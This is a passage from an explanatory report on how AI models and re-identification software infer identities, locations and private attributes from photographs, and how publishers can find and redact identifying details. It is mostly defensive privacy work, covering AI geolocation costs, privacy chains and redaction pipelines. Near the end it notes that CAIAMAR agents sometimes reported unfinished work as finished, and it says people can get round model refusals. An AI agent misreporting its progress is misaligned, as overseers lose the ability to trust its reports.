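The point about changing clothes has strong evidence behind it. Researchers distinguish tests in which people wear the same outfit in both pictures from tests in which they have changed, and accuracy differs widely between the two:

| Test set | Who is in it | Clothes | Rank-1 accuracy |
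|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 1,501 people at a campus supermarket in Beijing | Same | 96.5% |
| PRCC | 221 people, two outfits each | Changed | 64.1% |
| LTCC | 152 people, 2 to 14 outfits each | Changed | 42.9% |
| VC-Clothes | 512 characters from a video game | Changed | 86.3% |

The same-clothes figure comes from *Thinking Before Matching* (2026), and the changed-clothes figures come from *QA-ReID* (2026). *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes the three changed-clothes sets. The game characters are the easiest, which is a reason to give them the least weight.

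*MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) trains software to recognise people who have changed clothes, using difficult examples: different people who look alike, and the same person in two outfits that look as different as possible. The software learns to tell the lookalikes apart and to match the person across the two outfits, so it has to rely less on clothes and more on features such as body shape. This improved the best existing systems on PRCC and LTCC, but the researchers still call recognition across outfits an open problem.

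The changed-clothes scores also overstate the danger to somebody whose face is hidden, because these test sets leave faces uncovered. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues hid the faces but kept the clothes. Oh and colleagues' cross-day test combined hidden faces with changed clothes. Their complete system, tried on a larger group of people than the one in the first table, correctly named 23.9 per cent of them with every head blacked out. That was 12 times the rate for guessing, but it was still wrong about three times out of four. The objection therefore holds for a single picture that nobody can connect to others from the same day, but not for an album or a video in which people wear the same clothes throughout.

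Dressing alike also gives people some protection from being recognised. Zhang and colleagues had already noted that clothes are an unreliable cue in sports and military pictures. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues tested this on the Iranian footage, which includes many women in hijab and religious ceremonies at which most people wore black. Two leading programs reached rank-1 accuracies of 51.1 and 61.4 per cent, compared with 96.6 and 95.2 per cent on Market-1501. Unusual camera angles and poor lighting account for some of that difference. The programs did worse on women (35.0 and 45.6 per cent) than on men (59.8 and 68.3 per cent).

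Getting half right is still a high rate for people who dress alike, but the researchers had first trained both programs on footage from the same places. Programs trained only on Market-1501 got 8.8 and 12.1 per cent right. Ready-made software may therefore do much worse on a school's photographs than the published scores suggest.

Similar clothes also cause wrong matches. *Thinking Before Matching* shows an example in poor light where a system's top match for one person was somebody else, a dark silhouette on a bicycle. A viewer who acts on such a match pursues the wrong person, as the Florida investigators did with the black Durango.

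In the football photograph, the shared kit makes the players hard to identify as long as nothing else distinguishes them. The red boots make everyone on the team easier to identify, because a viewer who can rule out one player has 13 left.

### A study that found little effect from context

One result seems to conflict with this. In *The Phantom Menace*, Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024) concluded that context has little influence on whether vision-language models reveal who is in a picture. They collected 50 photographs of each of 500 celebrities and removed any photographs with the person's name written in them. They then asked five freely downloadable models about the pictures in various ways, sometimes asking directly for a name.

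To test the effect of context, they cut each person out of the photograph and placed them in front of a random landscape. They also pixelated the faces. Averaged over the five models, the results for the most direct question were:

| Picture | Share of pictures with the right name |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.2% |
| New landscape behind the person | 5.9% |
| Face pixelated | 6.5% |
| New landscape and pixelated face | 4.8% |

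The models' scores fell by only about one percentage point when the background changed, so they were not simply naming a footballer because of the stadium. But the scores were low to begin with, so the drop amounts to nearly a fifth of the right answers, which is hard to call negligible. The averages are also rough. Rewording a question could change a model's score by several points, and one model named more people after the researchers pixelated the faces than before.

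"Context" in this study means the background. The cut-out kept the person's clothes, hair and build, so the experiment does not measure how much those contribute. If anything, the last row supports the argument against hiding faces alone, because the models still named some people without the background or a clear view of the face. The pixelation was fairly coarse but may have left some facial information, so these identifications cannot be attributed to clothes and hair alone.

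The models also relied on what they had learned from pictures and captions on the web, and they named a celebrity more often if the name appeared more often in a large public collection of such material. A child in a local football team is unlikely to appear there under their own name, so a model like these would almost certainly fail to name the child, whatever the background showed. A neighbour, a relative or a re-identification program would instead match two photographs of the same child. The study did not test this, since it gave the models no second picture to compare, so its result is not a reason for a family to leave the boots, the dog or the church tower in view.

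## What changes when software reads these details

Most of the matches described so far don't need AI. A patient person with a map, a search engine and a few free evenings could find the football pitch, read the sponsor's name off the shirts and look through other parents' albums for the red boots. Few families have ever had anyone go to that much trouble to identify them. Anthropic made the same point about intelligence work in September 2026, writing that what protects people is often "not secrecy so much as cost". Much of the data needed to find someone is free or cheap, but analysts who can search and connect it are expensive.

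The idea is older than AI. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a journalists' group could not have the FBI's summary of a man's criminal record, even though the events in it were already public somewhere. The Court adopted the government's phrase "practical obscurity" and saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses across the country and a single computerised summary.

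In *Jones*, the 2012 case on GPS tracking, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated the cost of surveillance that had provided this protection. An FBI agent costs about $50 an hour, and following someone unnoticed takes about five agents, so the 28 days of tracking in *Jones* would have cost $168,000 at $250 an hour. They proposed as a rule of thumb for courts that a new way of tracking people violates expectations of privacy if it costs the police a tenth as much as the old one.

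### What 1,000 photographs cost

Shi and colleagues report that locating a picture with GeoTrace and Gemini-3-Flash costs $0.173, including web searches, although their total bill of $95.38 for 525 pictures works out to about $0.18 each. At the lower figure, locating 1,000 photographs costs $173, which would pay the five FBI agents for about 42 minutes.

If the pictures resemble those in the test, about 257 of the 1,000 answers will be within 1 km of the true place. The buyer doesn't know for certain which ones, and a person has to spend time finding out. The table assumes that a person needs an hour to locate a picture unaided and ten minutes to check an answer, and that labour costs $35 an hour, the rate Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) used for their own time in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*.

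| Method | Software | Labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person locates every picture | $0 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Software answers and a person checks everything | $173 | $5,833 | $6,006 |
| Software answers and nobody checks | $173 | $0 | $173 |

Under these assumptions, software makes the work about 200 times cheaper for someone who acts on unchecked answers, but only six times cheaper for someone who has to be right. Only the first saving meets Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test. Software therefore most helps people who can tolerate mistakes, such as a scammer sending thousands of messages.

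Software that makes these searches cheap and quick mainly exposes people whom nobody would previously have bothered to look for. It makes less difference when the pursuer is determined. A violent former partner was always willing to spend a few evenings searching, and the stalker who used the reflection in a victim's eyes had no help from AI.

### Cheaper reading of rooms and objects

Software can also infer private facts about people who are not in the picture. Tömekçe and colleagues give the example of a student's room with a football team's logo on the wall. OpenAI's GPT-4V recognised the Green Bay Packers and concluded that the occupant probably came from Wisconsin.

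The researchers collected ordinary pictures from Reddit, a site where most people post under pseudonyms, and inferred by eye what they could about the person who posted each one. They dropped any inference that the person's comments contradicted, which left 554 labels of eight kinds, including age, income, occupation and home location. GPT-4V, the best of seven models, matched 77.6 per cent of the labels overall and 76.4 per cent of those for pictures with no part of a person in view.

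The labelling took the researchers about 40 hours, or $1,400 of their time, while GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12. The test included only facts that a person could infer from the picture, so its accuracy figure doesn't show that three out of four pictures give their owner away. The scoring was also generous. GPT-4V got 87.0 per cent of home locations right if naming the correct country was enough, but 58.4 per cent if the answer had to be as precise as the label. It got income right less than half the time.

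Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the newer study *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, asked 251 volunteers for ten photographs each and for accurate information about 12 of their attributes, from daily routine to personality type. Their system, HolmesEye, profiled a person in about 3.5 minutes, compared with 11.5 minutes for a human analyst, and did 15.0 per cent better than people on abstract attributes such as personality. The volunteers had chosen photographs that hinted at the answers, so an ordinary album would probably reveal less. In practice, the gain in speed can be more than threefold, because the system runs unattended and one operator can run many profiles at once.

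### Searching whole archives

People in an archive used to be protected partly because it was too big to look through. Anthropic tested that protection using invented social media posts from two fictional protest movements. Models had to work out which accounts on four platforms belonged to the same person, and which people mattered to an investigation. A typical case contained 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes on average. The posts were repetitive and somewhat artificial, so the test is better evidence of speed than of accuracy on real accounts.

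Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used real people's writing. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers from their profiles and gave the profiles to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers say it relied on the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, and that what has changed is the cost. People who link their real names are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Both tests also used text rather than pictures, although captions and comments under photographs are text too.

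The photographs available to such software may include more than a family has chosen to post. Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 95 per cent of mobile apps ask for access to the user's photographs. Indoor pictures are also becoming searchable. *Спрятаться не выйдет даже в туалете* (Antipov, 2026) describes Raven, a police tool from the company GeoSpy that looks for a specific address from the interior of a room, with no GPS data and no view from a window. Raven presumably needs stored pictures of interiors for comparison. If so, a house with bathroom photographs still online from its last sale is easier to find than one that has never been on the market.

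### Combining weak details

Liu, Le and Carlsson, who introduced the term "privacy chains", built a system in 2025 to show how such a chain forms. They used about 11,000 pictures of celebrities, 1,500 of cars and 1,451 of tattoos. Six freely downloadable vision-language models answered ten questions about each picture, covering details such as clothing, activity, number plates and surroundings. A second program, built around a language model, searched a database of these answers for entries that seemed to concern the same person or object and arranged them into a story. It could also search online for more, and the researchers show it looking up a celebrity's date of birth, home address and phone number.

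The researchers blanked out those results and excluded online searches from their measurements. The study therefore measures how often the models' answers contain sensitive details, not how often a chain leads to a stranger's home. The models varied widely, with one naming the right celebrity in about half of its answers and another in about 2 per cent. Several revealed as much when asked for a neutral description as when asked a pointed question, so a filter that only screens for suspicious questions would miss much of the leakage.

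The six models read complete number plates correctly in 1.37 per cent of the cases checked. When the researchers passed pictures with visible plates to another model, it read 87.1 per cent of them. One program's weakness therefore gives people little protection if someone can add a second program that does the task well.

A chain is weakest where it assumes that two pictures show the same object or person. One of the published stories has a silver Bentley parked on grass near some people under an umbrella, and also parked by the sea. The pictures came from a collection made for recognising car models, so there may well have been two Bentleys. Another story places a koi tattoo on a person's back "or their arm", which suggests that the pictures show two people. Unless the pictures share a detail as distinctive as a licence plate, a chain can combine details from different people's lives and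 describe somebody who does not exist.

A model's ability to connect details seems to matter more than its ability to see them. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of more than 50 vision-language models on 36 kinds of personal attribute, concludes that the main source of risk is reasoning, not perception alone. That fits the football photograph, where the sign, the shirts and the boots are all easy to see but identify the child only in combination.

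### Use by people without skill

Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker has no special knowledge of geography, and the evidence mostly supports them. In the 2025 Californian test, Gemini 2.5 Pro located about three times as many pictures as untrained people with internet access. Skill still helps. GPT-5-mini placed more than twice as many pictures within 1 km when it used the researchers' method as when it was asked directly. But an expert has to work out a good method only once, and a company can then sell it to customers who don't know how it works.

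Anthropic expects this to benefit both individuals and small groups that could never have done such work and large organisations that already hold more data than their staff can read. The first category includes the stranger with a phone whom a parent might worry about, and the second includes any company that has kept years of customers' photographs.

### Who uses it, and against whom

Privacy International lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing, profiling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) among the immediate risks. It also warns that people who expect software to identify them may stop speaking out or going to demonstrations.

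Companies have a commercial motive to infer personal information from these details. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), a study of inferences from everyday personal videos, notes that app providers and their partners may want to infer users' health, religion or politics to build detailed profiles. Privacy International says social media platforms could also make money from locations they infer. Users might never find out, because a company can infer a home town from the background of a video without asking for permission to use the phone's GPS.

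Scammers can use a location to make a message more believable. ABC7 Chicago's *AI scammers may use vacation photos to expose travelers' locations, experts warn* (2026) reports McAfee's warning that criminals could work out where travellers are from holiday pictures posted in real time. McAfee sells security software, and its warning is about what scammers could do, so it is weak evidence of how often they do it. Waiting until after the holiday to post the pictures is still an easy precaution.

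Journalists use the same abilities to check pictures from wars, and investigators use them to find abused children. Since 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, has published objects cropped from the backgrounds of abuse images and asked the public to recognise them, because no police force has staff who can recognise every shampoo brand and hotel curtain. Software that recognises such objects could save weeks, and in this work even leads that are right one time in four are useful. The software can also help publishers find details to hide in their own images.

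### Wrong answers that sound right

These tools are useful for leads partly because a professional checks the leads. Even Gemini-3-Flash put some of the GeoTrace pictures in the wrong country. Lermen and colleagues' agent gave wrong names for 25 of the 338 profiles, about one in ten of the names it offered. A wrong name can belong to a real person who had nothing to do with the account. The test also included only profiles whose owners the agent could find. If the person in a picture has left no trace online, as many children have not, any name the software gives is wrong.

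A model can reason sensibly and still give the wrong location, and someone who reads only its explanation might find it convincing. In Anthropic's test on anonymous Twitter posts, one user had written a memorial to a grandmother that included her surname. Two models searched surname or genealogical records and found the right metropolitan area for the family, but their final answers were 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

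These mistakes often harm someone other than the person who makes them. A newspaper that names the wrong town can print a correction, and a scammer who names the wrong resort wastes one message, but the woman whom Florida investigators charged over another driver's crash went to jail. The harm from wrong guesses about personal attributes is harder to see. A lender that relied on income guesses as poor as GPT-4V's could turn people away without their ever finding out that a photograph was the reason.

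### What AI companies do

AI companies' policies forbid much of this. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit monitoring or profiling people without their authorisation, and Anthropic's policy of the same year prohibits tracking someone's physical location without consent. Enforcing these rules depends on the company noticing a breach. Anthropic says it has added classifiers, programs that screen requests, after finding people misusing its models for surveillance and weapons development. It concedes that the classifiers will be imperfect because the same skills have legitimate uses.

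Models also refuse some requests. When Tömekçe and colleagues asked GPT-4V directly for private attributes, it refused 54.5 per cent of the time, and its accuracy over all the questions was only 20.6 per cent. People can get round refusals, and a company can't enforce them on a model that someone has downloaded. Refusals still stop some casual users, the people who have only recently become able to do this work, because of AI. But a model that refused every question about location would also fail the journalist, and the tourist who wants to know which castle is in an old postcard.

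A possible compromise is to answer less precisely when a picture looks private. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, published in October, tested this on four small, freely downloadable models. They used pictures that people had sorted into three levels:

- no location, or nothing more precise than a continent or similar region;
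- the country or city;
- the exact place, as for a famous landmark.

The unmodified models answered at the right level for only 28 to 47 per cent of the pictures, and adding a written privacy policy to their instructions hardly helped. But a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, just before it began to answer, could recover the right level 54 to 59 per cent of the time. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about what was appropriate that their answers did not reliably reflect.

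The method first uses the model's internal activity to choose a level of detail. Then, while the model writes, the method shifts that activity in a direction that the researchers had linked to vaguer or more detailed answers. For the middle level it changes nothing. On three of the models, this raised the share of answers at the right level to between 54 and 59 per cent. One of them still gave too much detail for 31 per cent of the pictures, down from 44 per cent.

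Even a perfect version could use only what the picture shows. The model might well name a football pitch because it looks public, even if one of the players lives at an address that a parent must not discover. The system also can't determine whether the person asking about a private house owns it. It works only where the provider controls the model, so it would not restrain someone running an unmodified copy on their own computer.

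### Pictures already published

In its 1989 opinion, the Supreme Court noted that common-law privacy protection for a fact had depended partly on "the extent to which the passage of time rendered it private". A face in an old newspaper, for example, became harder to find as years passed and fewer people remembered it.

As models improve, they can infer more from the same photographs. Tömekçe and colleagues found that the ranking of models on their attribute test closely matched the ranking on a general test of visual understanding, so progress on ordinary tasks tends to bring progress on this one. In Anthropic's tests, the stronger Mythos Preview placed more than twice as many photographs within 1 km of where they were taken as Claude Sonnet 5 did. In an album of 1,000 similar pictures, it would place 138 more within that distance.

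Refusals will also protect people less if models with freely downloadable weights catch up. Kimi K3, one such model, already located more of those photographs to within 1 km than Sonnet 5 did. An old picture can also be compared with records that did not exist when it was published, such as a classmate's newly scanned album or a house sale listing with photographs of every room.

Testing a picture today shows only what current software can do with it. A school that releases match photographs should therefore remove details that the best current model can detect but can't yet link to a place. It can also take each season's pictures offline when the season ends, which leaves fewer for later models to search. Deletion doesn't remove copies held elsewhere, though, and it may not fully work even on the original site. Tech Times UK's *'Are You F\*\*\*ing Kidding Me?'* (2026) reports a mother's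 claim, in a viral video, that Meta's AI assistant brought up photographs she had deleted and pieced together where she was. Meta says it has resolved the problem.

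## Finding the details before a picture is released

A publisher can hide only the details that someone has found. For a single photograph, a careful look may be enough. For a season of match pictures or a video, software does most of the searching, in roughly this order:

1. Fixed detectors, each trained on one kind of object, mark people and number plates.
2. A text reader marks writing.
3. A detector that accepts written descriptions marks other objects, such as "red football boots".
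4. A vision-language model looks over the whole scene and names anything else that could identify someone.
5. A person checks the result.

Fixed detectors are quick but find only what their developers trained them to find. A vision-language model may detect details that nobody thought to list, such as a dog or an odd window display, but it is slower and less consistent.

### What counts as private

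Before software can find private details in a picture, someone has to decide what it should look for. A common starting point is VISPR, a collection of about 22,000 Flickr photographs labelled for 67 private attributes, which are based on American and European privacy law and the rules of social networks. *Connecting Pixels to Privacy and Utility* (Orekondy, Fritz and Schiele, 2018) introduced the Visual Redactions dataset, for which five annotators spent about 800 hours outlining 24 kinds of detail in 8,473 of those photographs.

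The 24 kinds include plates, names, home addresses and landmarks. They do not include pets, so a tool built on the list would leave the dog visible in the football photograph. The researchers also dropped 11 attributes, such as religion, occupation and sport, because the whole scene usually reveals them. They advise against sharing a picture of someone worshipping in a church.

Other collections are unbalanced. In *Seeing Without Exposing*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present one with 32,491 images and 22 kinds of private content, but 30,000 of the images are portraits and only 44 show number plates. A good average score on such a collection is weak evidence that a system can find plates.

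People agree fairly well about where a detail is, but less well about whether it is private. In the Visual Redactions work, annotators' outlines of people matched a reference outline by 93.8 per cent. Tsaprazlis and colleagues had two people judge 65 pictures against 22 attributes, and the two gave the same answer 87.4 per cent of the time. Most attributes are absent from most pictures, so they would have agreed about 64 per cent of the time by chance. When combining the labels, the researchers counted a detail as private only if both people did. A publisher should instead cover anything that either checker would cover.

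Whether a picture is labelled private also depends on the dataset's labelling rules. *The impact of abstract and object tags on image privacy classification* (2025) compares several datasets. In VISPR, one listed attribute is enough to make a picture private. In PrivacyAlert, three to five people vote after imagining that they took the picture and know the people in it. They may judge the picture differently from a stranger who appears in the background.

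Even the owners of pictures differ about what they would give up. Jin and colleagues showed 25 people original and protected versions of pictures in six sharing scenarios, and the participants chose the protected version in 106 of 150 responses. *Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) leaves the decision to whoever uses the tool. That seems right, since no published list of identifying details can include everything that might identify a particular person, such as a child's boots.

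### Setting the confidence threshold

A detector gives each region it proposes a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software covers every region that scores above a threshold the operator sets. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer plates (higher recall) but usually covers more things that are not plates (lower precision). CAIAMAR, the street-scene system that Aufschläger and colleagues presented in March 2026, uses a threshold of 0.05 for plates and 0.25 for people.

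Privacy protection favours recall because a needless blur spoils only a few pixels, while nobody can take back a published plate. If an exposed plate does *M* times as much harm as a needless blur, it makes sense to blur a region that has a probability *p* of being a plate when *pM* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must exceed 1/(1 + *M*). A threshold of 0.05 is right if an exposed plate is 19 times as bad as a needless blur, and a threshold of 0.9 is right if the blur is nine times as bad as the exposure.

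A detector's scores are rarely accurate probabilities, and the same score can mean different things in two detectors. Operators therefore have to find the right setting by testing on pictures like their own.

Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, compared several tools in November on PP4AV, a public set of 3,203 driving images with 7,787 labelled plates:

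| Tool | Plates protected | Plates left exposed | Regions covered that held no labelled plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur, threshold 0.9 (its default) | 13.0% | 6,771 | 16 |
| EgoBlur, threshold 0.5 | 34.1% | 5,132 | 324 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 87.9% | 942 | 1,028 |
| FM-Anonymize (the researchers' own) | 95.5% | 351 | 7,333 |

EgoBlur's developers designed it for video from camera glasses, so driving images are a hard test for it. Even so, its default setting left about seven in eight plates exposed, with almost no false alarms. FM-Anonymize needlessly covered a little over two regions per picture. That matters little in a driving dataset or a football photograph, but it matters more to a newspaper if the patch covers a protester's placard.

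### Tiles for small plates

Changing the detection threshold does not help if a plate is too small for the detector to propose it. Many detectors first shrink each picture to a fixed size. FM-Anonymize relies on SAM 3, which resizes every input to a square 1,008 pixels wide, so a plate 30 pixels wide in a frame 2,200 pixels wide shrinks to about 14 pixels. If the operator cuts the frame into square tiles 1,200 pixels wide and runs the model on each, the same plate is about 25 pixels wide after resizing. The tiles have to overlap so that a plate on a seam appears whole in at least one, and the software then merges duplicate detections.

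FM-Anonymize also enlarges the area around each vehicle and searches it separately. In the researchers' own test frames, which contained 610 plates, the full system failed to protect 40. It failed on 65 without tiles and on 113 without the enlarged vehicles. Enlarging a picture cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, and on PP4AV, whose images have a lower resolution, enlarging the vehicles protected one more plate and added 2,447 false alarms.

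*InFlux++* (2026), which presents a collection of videos in which the zoom keeps changing, ran EgoBlur on each full frame and on nine overlapping tiles enlarged to twice their size. It kept only detections with a score above 0.985. The threshold may be this high because ten searches per frame produce more false alarms than one. Given EgoBlur's results at 0.9, it probably excluded real plates as well.

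Thorough searching is also slow. FM-Anonymize takes about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card. At 30 frames a second, a ten-minute video has 18,000 frames and would take about 15 hours to process.

### What 95.5 per cent leaves behind

FM-Anonymize protected 97.8 per cent of the faces and 95.5 per cent of the plates in PP4AV. *Large-scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (Frome, Cheung and colleagues, 2009) described an early system of the same kind, which paired a detector tuned for high recall with a second stage that removed false alarms. Frome and colleagues reported that it blurred more than 89 per cent of faces and 94 to 96 per cent of plates.

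The plate tests differed, so their figures don't show a lack of progress over the 17 years between them. Google measured its system on its own street images and counted a plate if it was blurred enough. Buettner and colleagues tested on other people's images, without adjusting their settings for those images, and counted a plate as protected only if the software covered at least 80 per cent of the box around it.

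At 95.5 per cent, a publisher who releases pictures of 10,000 plates leaves up to 450 readable. Some of the 450 will be too small or blurred to read. Others are hidden well enough but fail the 80 per cent test, because FM-Anonymize paints over the slanted shape of the plate and can leave the corners of the box bare. When the researchers filled the whole box, the rate rose to 97.0 per cent, which would leave 300 plates in 10,000. The test can also be too lenient, since it lets a fifth of the plate stay uncovered, which is enough to show one character of seven.

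The face figure has a different gap, because FM-Anonymize deliberately leaves visible the backs of heads and any face it estimates to be less than eight pixels wide. Covering the tiny faces would have protected 37 more people in PP4AV but caused 28,199 more false alarms. The photo album experiments showed that software can often recognise people from behind, so a publisher who wants to prevent that has to detect whole bodies, as CAIAMAR does.

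The Associated Press (2009) reported that Hanspeter Thür, Switzerland's data protection commissioner, had demanded that Google take its Swiss Street View images offline because many faces and licence plates were unblurred or poorly blurred.

### A plate in 30 frames of video

A car that crosses the picture in one second appears in about 30 frames, and one readable frame is enough to expose its plate. If the software protects the plate in 95.5 per cent of frames and its misses are independent, the chance that it protects all 30 is 0.955³⁰, or about 25 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require protecting the plate in 99.83 per cent of frames.

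The misses are correlated. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a plate that is tilted, dirty or half hidden behind a railing in one frame is usually still so in the next. If the misses were perfectly correlated, the software would miss the same 4.5 per cent of plates in every frame and never miss the rest. The real pattern lies somewhere between that and fully independent misses.

Tracking software follows an object from frame to frame. If the detector finds a plate in any frame, the tracker can cover it in the others too:

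| How misses fall | Plates hidden in all 30 frames, no tracking | With perfect tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| On the same plates every time | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Tracking a plate across video frames corrects scattered misses, but it doesn't help when the detector never finds the plate. Such a plate also leaves a viewer the most images to work with, and software can combine several poor images of a plate into a readable one.

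The tracker should run backwards as well as forwards. A detector may not find the plate of an approaching car until the car is close, and only backward tracking covers the earlier frames. *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of first-person videos for emergency medical services, used this method for faces. It first blurred each frame separately with EgoBlur, then ran a second detector and tracked the detections in both directions to catch faces that were partly hidden or in profile. FM-Anonymize searches for plates in single frames, and its developers plan to add tracking.

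Tracking software can lose a car that passes behind a bus, or carry a false detection through a whole scene. The frames to check by eye are those where a track starts, stops or jumps.

### Text and described objects

A text reader should err towards covering for the same reason as a plate detector, and doing so takes less away from the picture. Each piece of private text in the Visual Redactions pictures took up less than 1 per cent of the image on average. When Orekondy and colleagues asked people to judge blacked-out versions, a patch four times the size of the text removed very little of the picture's meaning. A patch smaller than the text often left the text recognisable.

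Detectors that accept written descriptions can search for things that no fixed detector covers, but how well they work depends on the wording. Jin and colleagues compared three ways of describing the same clues and measured how often the detector's best box fitted the intended object. Concrete phrases such as "yellow stop sign beside road" succeeded 89 per cent of the time, free-form explanations of why something was revealing 76 per cent, and bare labels such as "sign" 64 per cent. Even the concrete phrases led to the wrong region about one time in nine, so someone has to check the boxes before the software edits anything.

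Descriptions are also the easiest way to adapt a search to local rules. Buettner and colleagues wrote theirs for Germany, where mopeds and e-scooters carry small insurance plates and a bike rack repeats the plate of the car it hangs on. To avoid false alarms, FM-Anonymize discards plates it finds outside a vehicle, so it would discard the plate on a rack if "bike rack" were not on its list of things that carry plates. Such additions saved two of the 610 plates in the researchers' German recordings and none in PP4AV.

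The details to check for vary by country. Some American states require no front plate, so a taxi's fleet number may be the only identifier visible from the front. In 2009 Google promised a stronger blur for Swiss plates alone, because their characters are larger than those on other countries' plates.

A tool that finds every plate can still miss a phone number on the side of a plumber's van, and the number is easier to look up than the plate. Buettner and colleagues found that adding the word "text" to the search of each vehicle was enough to pick up company names on vans. If a van like that is parked beside the football pitch, the parent should cover the phone number as carefully as the plate.

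### Reviewing the whole scene

CAIAMAR shows how fixed detectors and reasoning models can divide the work. The fixed detectors run first, on people, plates and traffic signs. Three AI agents, programs built around AI models, then take turns:

- The *auditor* uses a vision-language model to look for remaining details, such as a company logo on a car or belongings visible through a window.
- The *orchestrator* keeps track of what the others have done and decides whether to continue.
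- The *generative agent* zooms in on each find, marks its exact outline and replaces it.

The auditor then checks the picture again with everything already treated blacked out, so that the model looks only at what is left. The cycle ends when the auditor finds nothing more, or after three rounds.

On 1,525 street scenes from European cities, the agents found 1,107 details that the fixed detectors had missed. These included 635 markings on vehicles, 418 pieces of text, and 17 items such as motorcycles with visible plates. The last group suggests that the detectors missed some plates even at a threshold of 0.05. Nobody compared the 1,107 details with human judgments, so some may be harmless. The full process took 133.5 seconds per picture, about twice as long as the fixed detectors and their edits alone. At that rate, 1,000 pictures would take 37 hours.

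The agents could not replace the detectors. On the Visual Redactions pictures, where they had to find everything themselves, they covered 25.85 per cent of the private pixels, compared with 78.02 per cent for a detector trained on that dataset. They did badly on faces and bodies, partly because they zoomed in too far and lost the surroundings. The auditor also returns at most five details per pass, so a picture of a crowded shopping street can contain more than it can find in three rounds. The developers had to add checks because agents sometimes reported work as finished when it was not.

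Dinh and Jin used a model for a simpler job, sorting pictures into private and safe, and deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss less:

| What the model looked for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Any private attribute | 97.5% | 79.3% |
| Faces | 85.0% | 92.7% |
| Vehicles | 82.9% | 43.5% |
| Signs of someone's opinions | 77.8% | 66.5% |

Out of 1,000 private pictures, 25 would pass as safe. The score for all attributes together is the highest because the model needs to detect only one private detail to flag a picture that has several. A picture flagged for a face counts as a success even if the model overlooked the car. A single result for the whole picture doesn't show a publisher what to cover, so the publisher needs a result for each kind of detail.

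The evidence on how well models judge privacy is mixed. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025) found them inconsistent and poor overall, though newer models have probably improved. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that models flag more than people do. Some of the extra flags may be correct, since *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) found that models picked up age group, gender and hair colour that human annotators had sometimes left out. For this step, a model that flags too much is better than one that flags too little.

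The model needs the unedited picture as input, so a publisher who sends it to a commercial service shares the details they are trying to hide. This is one reason Aufschläger and colleagues run everything on their own machines.

### The street sign

CAIAMAR treats traffic signs as public information, so it looks for them only to mark them as off limits to the agents. A direction sign naming a town would stay in the picture. The auditor's list of private details includes house numbers, so the system could remove a house's number but keep the sign that leads to its street.

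The sign's text is public, but the fact that a particular child stood beside it on a Saturday morning may not be. The Visual Redactions list includes locations and landmarks as private for that reason. CAIAMAR also exempts traffic signs at a score of only 0.2, which leaves more doubtful objects uncovered. If it mistakes a club's notice board for a traffic sign, the board stays visible. The reasoning that justifies a threshold of 0.05 for plates calls for a high threshold for exemptions.

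One argument for leaving signs uncovered is that developers of self-driving cars need them to be legible. Covering signs may also do little by itself to hide a location. Jin and colleagues blurred all the text that an older detector could find in 500 street scenes, leaving the buildings and road layouts visible. The share of scenes that a commercial model placed within half a kilometre of their true location fell only from 40.2 to 37.6 per cent, or by 13 pictures.

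That result is an average over frames from a car's camera, many of which may have had no useful sign. In a picture of a playing field surrounded by trees, a sign may be the only clue to the town. Shi and colleagues found that precise guesses rely mostly on small, distinctive local clues, and a sign can be one of them.

Jin and colleagues' software lets the user choose how precisely a picture may reveal its location, then proposes removing only the clues that would reveal more than that. If the user sets the limit at the city, it would propose removing a street sign but not a general style of architecture. A publisher without such software can ask whether they would be willing to print the sign's text in the caption. A club reporting on its own home match would be, so it can leave the sign in, but a parent hiding from a former partner would need to remove the sign and any recognisable church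 tower.

### The human check

People also miss private details. Orekondy and colleagues showed workers pictures in which software had blacked out the private details that annotators had marked by hand. For 6 per cent of the pictures, most workers said they could still see a private detail. In over half of these cases the workers had misread the question, but in others the annotators had overlooked a person in the distance, or the shadow of a wheelchair revealed a disability.

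The reviewer should see the software's uncertain detections first, along with a sample of the pictures in which it found nothing. The sample has to be large, because a small one can miss many errors. If a reviewer checks 100 pictures out of 1,000 and finds no missed details, as many as 3 per cent, or about 30 pictures, could still have something exposed. For an album of 40 match photographs, it is easier to check them all.

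Two reviewers with different knowledge will find more details than two with the same knowledge. Even a stranger to the family is likely to notice the club's name and the street sign, but only someone who knows the child will see that the boots and the dog matter.

People who appear in the pictures can also report details that others missed. Google says on its Swiss Street View page that its automatic blurring works in 99 per cent of cases, and it will blur a whole person, car or house on request. Such requests come after publication, when others may already have copied the picture.

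## Covering, replacing or leaving out the details

Once a publisher has found an identifying detail, they can cover it, blur it, crop it out, replace it or withhold the whole picture. Blurring is the most familiar of these methods and removes the least information.

| Method | What it destroys | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
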